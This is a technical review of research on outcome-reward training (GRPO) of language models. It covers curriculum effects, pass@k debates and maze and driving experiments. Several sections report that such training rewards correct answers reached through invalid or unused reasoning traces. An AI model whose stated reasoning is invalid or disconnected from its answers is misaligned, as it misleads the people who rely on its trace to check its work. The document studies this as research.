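The proofs of both theorems use the fact that, after jumping to an unrelated vertex, the model is equally likely to finish at either end because the two chains have the same shape. The reward then contains no information about the steps before the jump.

In a simplified version with a very long chain, the model steps forward with probability f, steps back with probability b, and otherwise makes a random jump. Let r be the chance that it gets one place closer to the end before any jump. It can do this by stepping forward immediately, or by stepping back and then gaining two places, so r = f + br². From d steps away, the chance of reaching the end without a jump is rᵈ, and the chance of a correct answer is ½ + ½rᵈ.

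| Forward, backward, jump | Success from 3 steps | From 20 steps | From 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 67% | 50.04% | 50.00% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 80% | 51.6% | 50.01% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 92% | 66% | 53% |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 98% | 91% | 80% |

In the first row, a forward step has a token advantage of about +0.07 when the end is three steps away and +0.0002 when it is 20 steps away. Training on the short problems moves the model down the table, and its success on long problems rises even if it never trains on them. By the third row, 20-step problems also provide a useful signal.

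Half of all guesses are correct here, so the model still receives rewards on long problems. In a GRPO group of eight guesses, all eight would receive the same reward less than 1% of the time, so nearly every group would produce an update. These updates would be almost entirely noise, and discarding groups with identical rewards would not help.

The table also shows why training favours the direct route although the reward ignores length. Every extra step is another chance to jump to the wrong chain. If the model never jumped, even a wandering walk would eventually reach the correct end, and forward steps would have no advantage. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore need the assumption about switching. A model that started as the wandering walker would already earn nearly full reward, so training would change it little.

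### Experiments on chains

Ran-Milo and colleagues then dropped most of these assumptions. They trained all the parameters of a one-layer linear transformer from tiny random values, estimating the gradient from sampled rollouts. With starting vertices spread evenly along the chain, the model solved all test problems on chains of four and eight vertices and 99.3% on chains of 12. It solved 100%, 99.3% and 94.2% of the problems, respectively, by pure chain traversal. These runs capped the output at n + 1 tokens, which left little room for detours, so they are weaker evidence than the theorem for a preference for short routes.

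In another run on chains of 12, every training problem started within four steps of the end. The model still solved all test problems by chain traversal, including those that started 11 steps away. On chains of five, accuracy on the longest problems, the only ones tested, was higher when the training data included more short problems.

### Experiments with Qwen and Llama

For larger models, Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the chains with systems of equations. Each problem has 15 variables with values of 0 or 1, and a shuffled list of equations defines each variable as a constant or in terms of one or two others. The model has to find the value of one target variable. The difficulty level is roughly the number of variables on the longest path of dependencies leading to the target, so a level-15 problem involves all 15.

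They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two general-purpose models with three billion parameters each, for 800 steps using GRPO with groups of eight. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the output used separate tags for reasoning and answer. The test set contained 1,000 level-15 problems.

| Training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
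| All levels up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| All levels up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training only on the hardest problems left both models at or near chance, which is about 50% because every answer is 0 or 1. Training that stopped at level 10 worked far better, although it included no problems as hard as those in the test.

The gain from mixed training data came from the short problems rather than from its greater variety. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by comparing two training sets, each with three levels and the same share of level-15 problems. Training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%. However, training only on very simple problems also failed to carry over to the hardest ones, although it did carry over in the theorem and the chain experiments.

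In a second set of experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues used a 100-million-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions of up to ten arithmetic operations. They tested it on problems with 20 operations and counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct. The model solved 43% of the problems after training only on 20-operation problems and 85% after training on a mix of problems with ten to 20 operations. Ten-operation problems counted as simple because the model had already seen solutions of that length, so which problems are simple enough depends on the model.

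To find out which procedure the larger model had learned, the researchers used problems in which the relevant variables form a single chain. GPT-5.1 classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the dependencies back from the target and then computing forward. It was instructed to assess the procedure, not its correctness, so those 98 solutions may contain invalid steps.

### How far the theorem reaches

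The theorem concerns a much simpler system than a language model trained with GRPO. GRPO's average update on a prompt points in roughly the same direction as the exact gradient, but real training estimates that average from a few rollouts. In a deep network, no set of three numbers guarantees the same behaviour at every step. The model in the theorem also chooses from a short list of vertices and starts with a preference for the right direction.

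The task matters just as much. The chain model must use its trace because each step depends on the vertex written just before it. If a model can find the answer without a trace, the theorem gives no reason to expect a step-by-step procedure.

### Longer problems and gaps in difficulty

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different task in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Each problem gives an initial state and L operations, which the model has to apply in order before reporting the final state. The model can already carry out a single operation but has to learn which one comes next. Under the paper's assumptions, a wrong sequence almost never leads to the right final state, so this task has no equivalent of the wandering walk.

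They find that the gradient from problems of length L is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ), where Δ is the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. At Δ = 0.5, this factor is 0.016 for five steps and about 10⁻¹⁴ for 45. At Δ = 0.9, it is 0.059 for five steps and 0.0009 for 45. Training on short problems raises Δ until longer ones begin to contribute. Supervised fine-tuning on every intermediate state avoids this difficulty because each step has its own target.

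Unlike Ran-Milo and colleagues, they also analyse the gaps between levels of difficulty. If each length in the training mix is only a few times the previous one, problems of the next length start to contribute to training while the shorter ones still provide a signal. With larger gaps, training stalls for a long time before performance improves abruptly. In their small-scale experiments, a mix of lengths 5, 15 and 45 led to steady progress, while performance on the longer problems in a mix of 5 and 35 stayed near zero throughout.

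Language models trained with GRPO to multiply two numbers of equal length showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained on five-digit numbers. This was probably because nearly every group contained only wrong answers, since a guess at a long product is almost never right. Training on every length from three to nine digits produced steady progress from easier to harder problems. When trained on only three, six and nine digits, the model never learned the nine-digit problems.

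### Searching a tree

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy gradient can teach a small transformer to search a tree depth-first, following a branch to its end, then backing up and trying the next one. The model cannot see the tree in advance, and it earns a reward only if it reaches a hidden goal at the end of one branch.

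Training on only the shortest problems was not enough in this case. After the model trained on trees with one level of branches, its success rate on trees with l levels was at most of order 1/kˡ⁻¹, where k is the number of branches at each fork. A one-level tree has no inner forks, so the model never practised leaving one after trying all its branches. Once Yang and colleagues added two-level trees, the model could also search deeper trees. Chain identification needs only the forward step, which the model can practise even on one-step problems.

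The tree task also prevents wandering, because repeating a move at the same fork ends the attempt. When the goal is equally likely to be on any branch, every policy that always succeeds takes the same number of steps on average. If some branches are more likely to contain it, discounting the reward for later success favours a search that tries the most likely branches first.

### Planning paths on a fixed graph

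Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study a model that receives a start and a target and writes a path between them. The path is the final plan, and the reward is 1 only if every link exists and the path reaches the target. The reward therefore depends on every step of the plan, whereas in the chain task it depends only on the last vertex.

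Wang and colleagues prove that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no drift penalty, policy gradient has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the model has just generated. The benefit of policy gradient comes from exploration, which lets the model find correct paths missing from the original examples. In their experiments on a 100-vertex graph, further fine-tuning on the original examples reduced accuracy on new start–target pairs, while policy gradient improved it.

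Policy gradient also made the model's output less varied, even after the model had reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Eventually the model produced only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. A drift penalty preserved more variety but limited training accuracy. Like Ran-Milo and colleagues, they find that training can settle on one solution when the reward accepts several. But their theorems do not show that the remaining path is the shortest. In the chain task, training favors the direct route because detours risk ending on the wrong chain, and a model that already writes only valid paths does not have that risk.

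### When easy problems are too easy

Other experiments support mixing levels of difficulty. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained only on easy counting problems failed on harder ones, while models trained on a mix did consistently well across levels. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that a uniform mix of logic problems did better than a curriculum in several stages for the same training budget. In *h1* (2025), though, a curriculum built by joining existing problems into longer ones outperformed standard training on the same dataset.

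Easy problems can also discourage reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on easy problems mainly strengthened models' internal features for answering directly and doing basic calculations, and suppressed those for deliberate reasoning. Problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both calculation and multi-step reasoning. In the chain task, a short problem requires the same forward step as a long one, but an easy mathematics problem that the model can answer from memory gives it no practice in the steps that a harder one requires.

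## Whether training creates structure or selects what the model had

The chain model of Ran-Milo and colleagues could already take forward steps before training, and the reward made it take them more reliably. Researchers disagree about whether GRPO does more than this to real language models. Some think training only selects reasoning that the model already produced occasionally and makes it more frequent, while others think it can also create reasoning that the model could not produce before. Much of the evidence comes from sampling a model many times before and after training, and the two sides count successes differently.

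### Pass@k and the crossing curves

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples for a problem has the right answer, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c right answers and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k indicates how many problems the model can solve at all.

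Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its samples and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one sample, but the base model overtakes it from the seventh sample onwards.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models did better with one sample, but base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. This pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version with 128 samples.

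They also followed one GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

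The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on test problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on the test problems, and test pass@256 fell by more than four. Much of the later training therefore fitted the model to its training problems. The drop in pass@256 is avoidable, since three of the six algorithms compared ended level with the base model or slightly above it at 256 samples on the test problems.

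Yue and colleagues conclude that training selects from what the base model could already do. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 of 30 problems, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model also solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns by SFT from a stronger model's traces, raised pass@k at every k.

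### Lucky answers and valid traces

With enough samples, a model can get an answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning. The curves followed a similar pattern on the remaining 18 problems.

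They also read the traces behind right answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the counts were five of six for the base model, after they excluded one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. These checks support the claim that the base model can reason its way to rare successes, but they do not measure how many of its right answers come from sound reasoning.

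The counts also depend on how strictly the reader judges a trace. Yue and colleagues print as correct a base-model trace for a problem about 900 residents and their possessions. The trace gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the sum of 437 and 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel in a later subtraction, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but the trace is invalid in the same way as rollout 4 on the map.

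Yue and colleagues also measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's traces under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for text to which a model assigns high probability. On two AIME problems, the trained model's traces had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own traces. This is weak evidence about whether the traces contained a new idea, because perplexity averages over every token. If a 1,000-token trace depends on a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the trace's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

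### Counting a success only if the trace is correct

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts correct answers that base models reach through wrong reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B was asked to find a bound on the diagonal of any rhombus whose corners lie on a given hyperbola. It assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed the centre at the wrong point, but still got the correct answer, 480.

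Their alternative is *CoT-Pass@K*, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace. It uses the same formula but replaces c with the number of samples in which both the answer and the trace are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@K, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose answers the base model could not have memorised because the exam appeared after the model's training data ended. The benefit was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, because the base model soon found correct solutions too. There was no improvement on Minerva.

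A gap at K = 1,024 still does not distinguish a new solution from a very rare one. If the base model writes a valid solution once in 10,000 attempts, 1,024 samples will miss it 90% of the time. Training could make that solution common, and the trained model would lead at every K in the experiment even though the solution was not new.

### The theorem about correct traces

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why an outcome reward should favour correct reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, β the chance after an incorrect one, and q the share of traces that are correct. They assume that α is greater than β, which they call logical coherence, and that groups are large and contain both successes and failures. The average GRPO advantages are then

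- (1 − q)(α − β) / σ for correct traces, which is positive
- −q(α − β) / σ for incorrect traces, which is negative

For example, suppose that 20% of traces are correct, and that 90% of correct traces and 30% of incorrect ones lead to the right answer. The average advantage is then +0.97 for correct traces and −0.24 for incorrect ones, which is negative only because most incorrect traces lead to wrong answers. GRPO still gives each incorrect trace that reaches the right answer an advantage of about +1.18, and these traces produce 57% of the right answers.

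The assumption can fail on individual problems. In the earlier map example, writing the false sum 2 + 5 = 9 raised the chance of success from 85% to 95%, which reverses the inequality. Wen and colleagues accept that biases from pretraining can produce such cases and that GRPO would then reinforce incorrect traces.

They also conclude that the share of correct traces must rise steadily, but this does not follow from the sign of the averages. Suppose each trace had its own logit. One flawed shortcut to the right answer has a probability of 30%, a hundred different correct traces have 0.2% each, and 500 failing traces have 0.1% each. Half of all rollouts succeed, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The average update to a logit is proportional to the trace's probability times its advantage, which is 0.3 for the shortcut and 0.002 for each correct trace. After one update with step size 1, the shortcut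 rises from 30% to 37%, and the correct traces together fall from 20% to 18%. In a real model the correct traces share parameters and may rise together, but the theorem does not prove that they will.

The theorem does not support creation over selection either. It concerns traces that the model already samples, and Yue and colleagues say that training makes those traces more frequent.

### A language model as the judge

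The case for CoT-Pass@K therefore rests on an experiment that depends on a model judge. Reading so many traces by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to mark each trace three times. They report results under three rules, which require a trace to pass at least once, at least twice or all three times, and the gap on AIME appeared under each rule.

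Repeating the judge's checks reduces random mistakes but not systematic bias. The judge's instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. If base models write more tersely, the judge may reject reasoning that is correct but compressed, which would widen the measured gap between base and trained models. Accepting flawed reasoning would narrow the gap, because a base model that reaches many right answers through flawed reasoning gives the judge many chances to accept one by mistake. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, but the ones they print are mostly flawed base-model traces that the judge caught. Those examples are good evidence that the judge detects errors but weaker evidence that it accepts valid reasoning in an unfamiliar style.

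The judge's strictness may also explain part of the conflict with Yue and colleagues. They accepted the trace with the two cancelling sums when they read it, but the judge's instructions list calculation errors as faults.

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to see when reasoning improved. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose within the first 20 steps of 16 parameter updates each. Such a fast change is easier to explain if training was strengthening reasoning the model already had. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers had flawed traces.

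### Plans, knowledge and subproblems

Pass@k and CoT-Pass@K count solved problems but don't show which abilities improved. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tried to measure three abilities separately with a test set called SPARKLE. They took 2,564 mathematics problems and gave each one an outline plan, a list of relevant facts and theorems, and a series of subproblems leading to the answer. GPT-4.1 drafted and checked these additions, and graduate students validated them.

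They then trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 40,000 problems, followed by a second stage on 5,700 hard problems with parts of the solution supplied. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 35.2% to 65.0% after the first stage and 67.0% after the second.

| Test | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a plan | Worse on four of five benchmarks | About the same or slightly better, except on AIME 2024 (50.4% to 47.9% after stage two) |
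| Adding relevant knowledge | 5.4% worse on average | 4.3% better after stage one, 4.2% after stage two |
| AIME 2024, whole problem | 16.7% | 50.4% after stage two |
| AIME 2024, every subproblem correct | 3.3% | 17.5% after stage two |

Supplying a plan or a fact is an experimental change, so comparing results with and without it shows how that help affects a given model. The difference between the base and trained models is a before-and-after result for one training recipe, and it has several possible explanations. Wang, Ming and colleagues suggest that training helped the model use outside knowledge and form strategies that suit it. But the base model solved only 42.5% of GSM8K, and the first training stage raised this to 91.8%, so the base model may just have handled instructions and long prompts badly. The reward also included a bonus for correct formatting.

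They interpret the subproblem results as a continuing weakness, but the measure is demanding. A model that gets each of five subproblems right 70% of the time will get all five right only 17% of the time. The subproblems also follow a reference solution that the model may not need. On AIME 2024, the rate of solving every subproblem grew about fivefold with training, while the rate of solving whole problems grew threefold, so the model did get better at carrying out intermediate steps.

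### Attention heads that appear during GRPO

A language model's attention consists of many components called heads. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for heads that became important as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with GRPO. Every 100 steps, they estimated how much each of the model's connections contributed to its output and kept the strongest as a "circuit". They called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

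During GRPO, relatively few heads emerged, many later dropped out, and their number rose and fell with the reward. During SFT, many heads emerged and most stayed. The link with reward is an association, since the number of heads and the reward both come from the same changing model. The circuit comparison is also confounded, because the researchers built the base model's circuit from that model's typical opening to an answer and the trained model's circuit from an opening in the reasoning style. Some heads may therefore differ because the text differs.

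Park, Jeong and Kang tested the causal role of the attention heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K by halving their output in the base model. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on AIME 2024, but rose from 56% to 63% on MATH and from 38.5% to 42.1% on AMC. Strengthening the same heads by 30% raised accuracy on MATH to 60% and lowered it on AIME and AMC. These heads clearly affect the answers, although the AIME drop from halving their output is equivalent to solving one problem instead of four.

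The intervention was on the model before GRPO, so it also shows that the "emergent" heads already influenced answers before training. Park, Jeong and Kang likewise conclude that GRPO mainly re-optimises existing pathways. They also switched heads off completely in other models, including distilled and SFT-trained ones, but those tests provide little evidence about the heads that emerged during GRPO. In a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, switching off the reasoning heads raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3%.

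### Controlling which strategies the model knows

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly which solutions a model like Qwen2.5 saw in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether any of its reasoning is new. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reduced this uncertainty by writing problems in an invented notation. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, with a random symbol for each number. The model must either find the result of applying several operations to a starting value or find the starting value from the result.

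A model can work forwards through the operations or backwards by undoing them. Either strategy can solve either type of problem, but a model using the mismatched one must set up and solve an equation. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one strategy or both, using SFT on problems of two to five steps. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer.

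| Strategies in the worked examples | Accuracy after SFT, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after GRPO, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both, at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

After SFT, the model that knew both strategies picked between them at random. GRPO trained it to match the strategy to the problem. The models that knew only one strategy improved on the problems that suited it and made essentially no progress on the others. Since the researchers varied only the worked examples, this is causal evidence that the strategies available before GRPO limited what it achieved. No new strategy appeared, but the researchers tested only one small model for up to 1,000 steps, so they can't rule out that one could.

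Selecting a strategy the model already had can also look like creating a new one. When 90% of the GRPO problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the traces came to use it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking in models such as DeepSeek-R1 may have become more frequent for the same reason. Selection accounted for only part of the improvement. The model also made fewer errors after choosing the suitable strategy, so GRPO improved how well it carried out familiar procedures on problems longer than any in the worked examples.

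### Putting known skills together

A procedure can be new even if every step in it is familiar. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. They used GRPO to train one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as one insertion, and another on sequences in which each operation acts on the previous result. Both versions received a reward only for the final output.

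Training on single operations improved those operations but gave little or no gain on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest on a task that requires combining results from separate branches. All versions of the model handled that task's single operations almost perfectly, but the performance of the version trained only on single operations fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

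This is partly because errors accumulate over a sequence, as in the chain task. He et al. add that sequences produce intermediate states that are rare in single-operation training, and that a model may handle these states badly.

Other studies also indicate that the reward has to depend on combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second required the answer to the first. On problems with three parts, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively. The gain on three-part problems is hard to explain as memorisation of two-part ones.

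Park, Kaur and Arora examined the structure of models' solutions in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025). In their task, a model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning alone, models solved problems with more numbers than those in training, and problems whose solutions had tree shapes they had not trained on. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

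These results make a strict version of the selection view hard to defend, because training can produce reliable combinations beyond the training problems. But they leave its claim about the ingredients largely intact. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) controlled those ingredients by using invented biographies, whose facts pretraining could not have supplied. The model had to combine facts stored in its parameters with new facts in the prompt. SFT on the combined task reached 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap, but only when the model had first mastered each skill separately through SFT.

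Gains have been small when a problem requires a skill or kind of solution that the model lacks. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of solution. When He and colleagues moved their sequence-trained models to tasks with unfamiliar skills, such as building search trees for points in several dimensions, performance improved only modestly.

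## Correct plans with invalid or unused reasoning

In mathematics, how many reasoning traces count as sound depends on how strict the human or model judging them is. Some planning tasks avoid this problem because a program can check the trace as rigorously as the plan. In one set of maze experiments, GRPO made the plans more accurate, but the share of correct plans with a valid trace fell by nearly half. Experiments with driving models have also tested whether the plan depends on the trace at all.

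### Validating a search trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with a smaller vocabulary, which reduced them to about 380 million parameters. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the A* search algorithm solving it, and the resulting path.

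A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of those it has explored. At each step it explores the open cell with the lowest score, which is the number of steps from the start plus an estimate of the steps left to the goal. The trace records each operation in five tokens, which give the operation's name, the cell's two coordinates and its two costs. A "create" operation puts a cell on the open list, and a "close" operation moves it to the closed list. Once the goal is on the closed list, the recorded operations determine the path.

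The validator replays the trace and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if an operation is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that is not next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that is not on the open list. The trace must also close the goal, and the path it implies must match the final plan. A separate check accepts the plan if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

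Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm, and another on 500,000 mazes with randomly scattered walls, which can have loops. They tested each model on new mazes of the type it was trained on. The first solved 79.9%, and 97.7% of its correct plans had valid traces. The second solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct plans had valid traces.

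Correct plans were less likely to have valid traces when mazes required longer searches. Another model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that required traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct plans had valid traces.

### Traces from the wrong maze

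To test whether the content of the traces mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled them between training problems, so that each maze kept its correct path but had the A* trace of an unrelated maze. They also trained a model on paths alone. The table gives plan accuracy on five types of maze. Kruskal and DFS are other methods of generating mazes without loops, and the caves are open chambers carved by a random walk.

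| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

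The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the other models on Wilson mazes and far better on caves and scattered walls. The scattered-wall models kept their advantage when the researchers changed the random starting parameters, and had similar results with a different shuffle of the traces.

Valid traces were therefore unnecessary for high accuracy in this setting. Irrelevant traces also led to much higher accuracy than no traces, but the experiment does not show why. The extra tokens may give the model more computation before it outputs a path, or learning to predict them may improve its parameters.

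Two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so the swap does not show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. Some separate evidence comes from the Wilson model with correct traces. In about 8% of its outputs, the trace followed every rule of A* but the plan was not the path the trace implied, so in those cases the model did not simply copy its plan from the trace.

### What GRPO did to the traces

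Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO on 10,000 further mazes of the same type, using groups of 16. They give no formula for the reward, but a later paper from the same group describes this kind of training as outcome-based. The scattered-wall model that had learned from correct traces changed as follows between the start and the last reported checkpoint, number 140:

| Test mazes | Plan accuracy | Valid traces among correct plans | Outputs with both correct |
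|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% | 36% → 33% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% → 68.8% | 93.0% → 49.9% | 41% → 34% |
| DFS | 19.9% → 27.9% | 85.4% → 50.5% | 17% → 14% |
| Caves | 62.1% → 91.2% | 85.2% → 45.7% | 53% → 42% |
| Scattered walls | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 46% → 39% |

The researchers write that validity fell from the mid-80s to the mid-50s per cent, but their figures in the third column show a larger drop, to between 43% and 52%.

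The last column, which multiplies the previous two, shows that by the end the model was also producing fewer outputs with both a correct plan and a correct trace. New successes with flawed traces therefore explain only part of the drop. The decline in fully correct outputs happened late in training. Across all test mazes, the share of outputs with an error-free trace rose from 39.7% to 41.8% by checkpoint 70, then fell to 32.8%. The model increasingly closed cells that were not on the open list, which was the first error in 18% of outputs at the start and 40% at the end.

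The validity measure is strict, because one wrong operation invalidates the whole trace. A trace of 3,500 tokens contains 700 operations. If each operation independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, only half of these traces will be valid. A fall in validity from 87% to 48% could therefore occur if the error rate rose from about one operation in 5,000 to one in 1,000. The outcome reward allowed errors to accumulate, but the model's search may still have been mostly correct.

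By contrast, the Wilson model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct plans with valid traces rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. The accuracy of its counterpart trained on swapped traces rose more, from 83.3% to 99.5%, although that model never wrote a valid trace.

Models that had learned from a mixture of correct and swapped traces also became more accurate. With a quarter of the traces swapped, the share of correct plans on Wilson mazes that had valid traces rose from 85% to 92%. With three quarters swapped, it fell from 30% to 13%. These results fit the earlier analysis, in which the average update depends on whether the plan succeeds, not on whether the reasoning is true. But Valmeekam and colleagues report only one GRPO run per model, so chance may explain some of the differences between models.

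### A driving model that does not need its reasoning

Checking whether a trace is valid does not show whether the model uses it. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) investigated what the plan depends on in models that drive cars. They assembled about 50,000 examples from real driving recordings. The model receives images from eight cameras and text giving the car's current velocity, its motion over the past three seconds and its next navigation target. It writes a trace about lanes, traffic lights and other road users that ends in a driving decision, then predicts the car's position and velocity for the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the training traces and was given the path the human driver took.

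The researchers used SFT to train versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on data with different parts removed. They scored the plans from 0 to 100 in two ways. The open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's path. The closed-loop score measures collisions, progress, compliance with traffic rules and comfort in a simulation where the car follows the model's plans.

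| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No images, no reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| With reasoning, no past motion | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| With reasoning, no past or current motion | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| With reasoning, no motion or navigation data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

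Removing the reasoning did not change the scores, and neither did removing both the reasoning and the images, even in the hardest scenarios, such as turns and lane changes. Removing the data on the car's motion made the scores much worse, though some of that was unavoidable because images from a single moment do not show the car's speed. Over three seconds, a car's current and recent motion largely determine its path, so the task gave the model little need to reason.

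Every version of Qwen without the motion data was trained to reason, so the ablations do not test whether reasoning would help a model that lacked those data. The closest comparison is with OmniDrive, a different driving model that Song and colleagues trained on separate tasks, such as detecting objects and planning, without traces leading up to the plan. With no motion or navigation data, it scored 57.3 and 79.7, slightly better than Qwen with reasoning.

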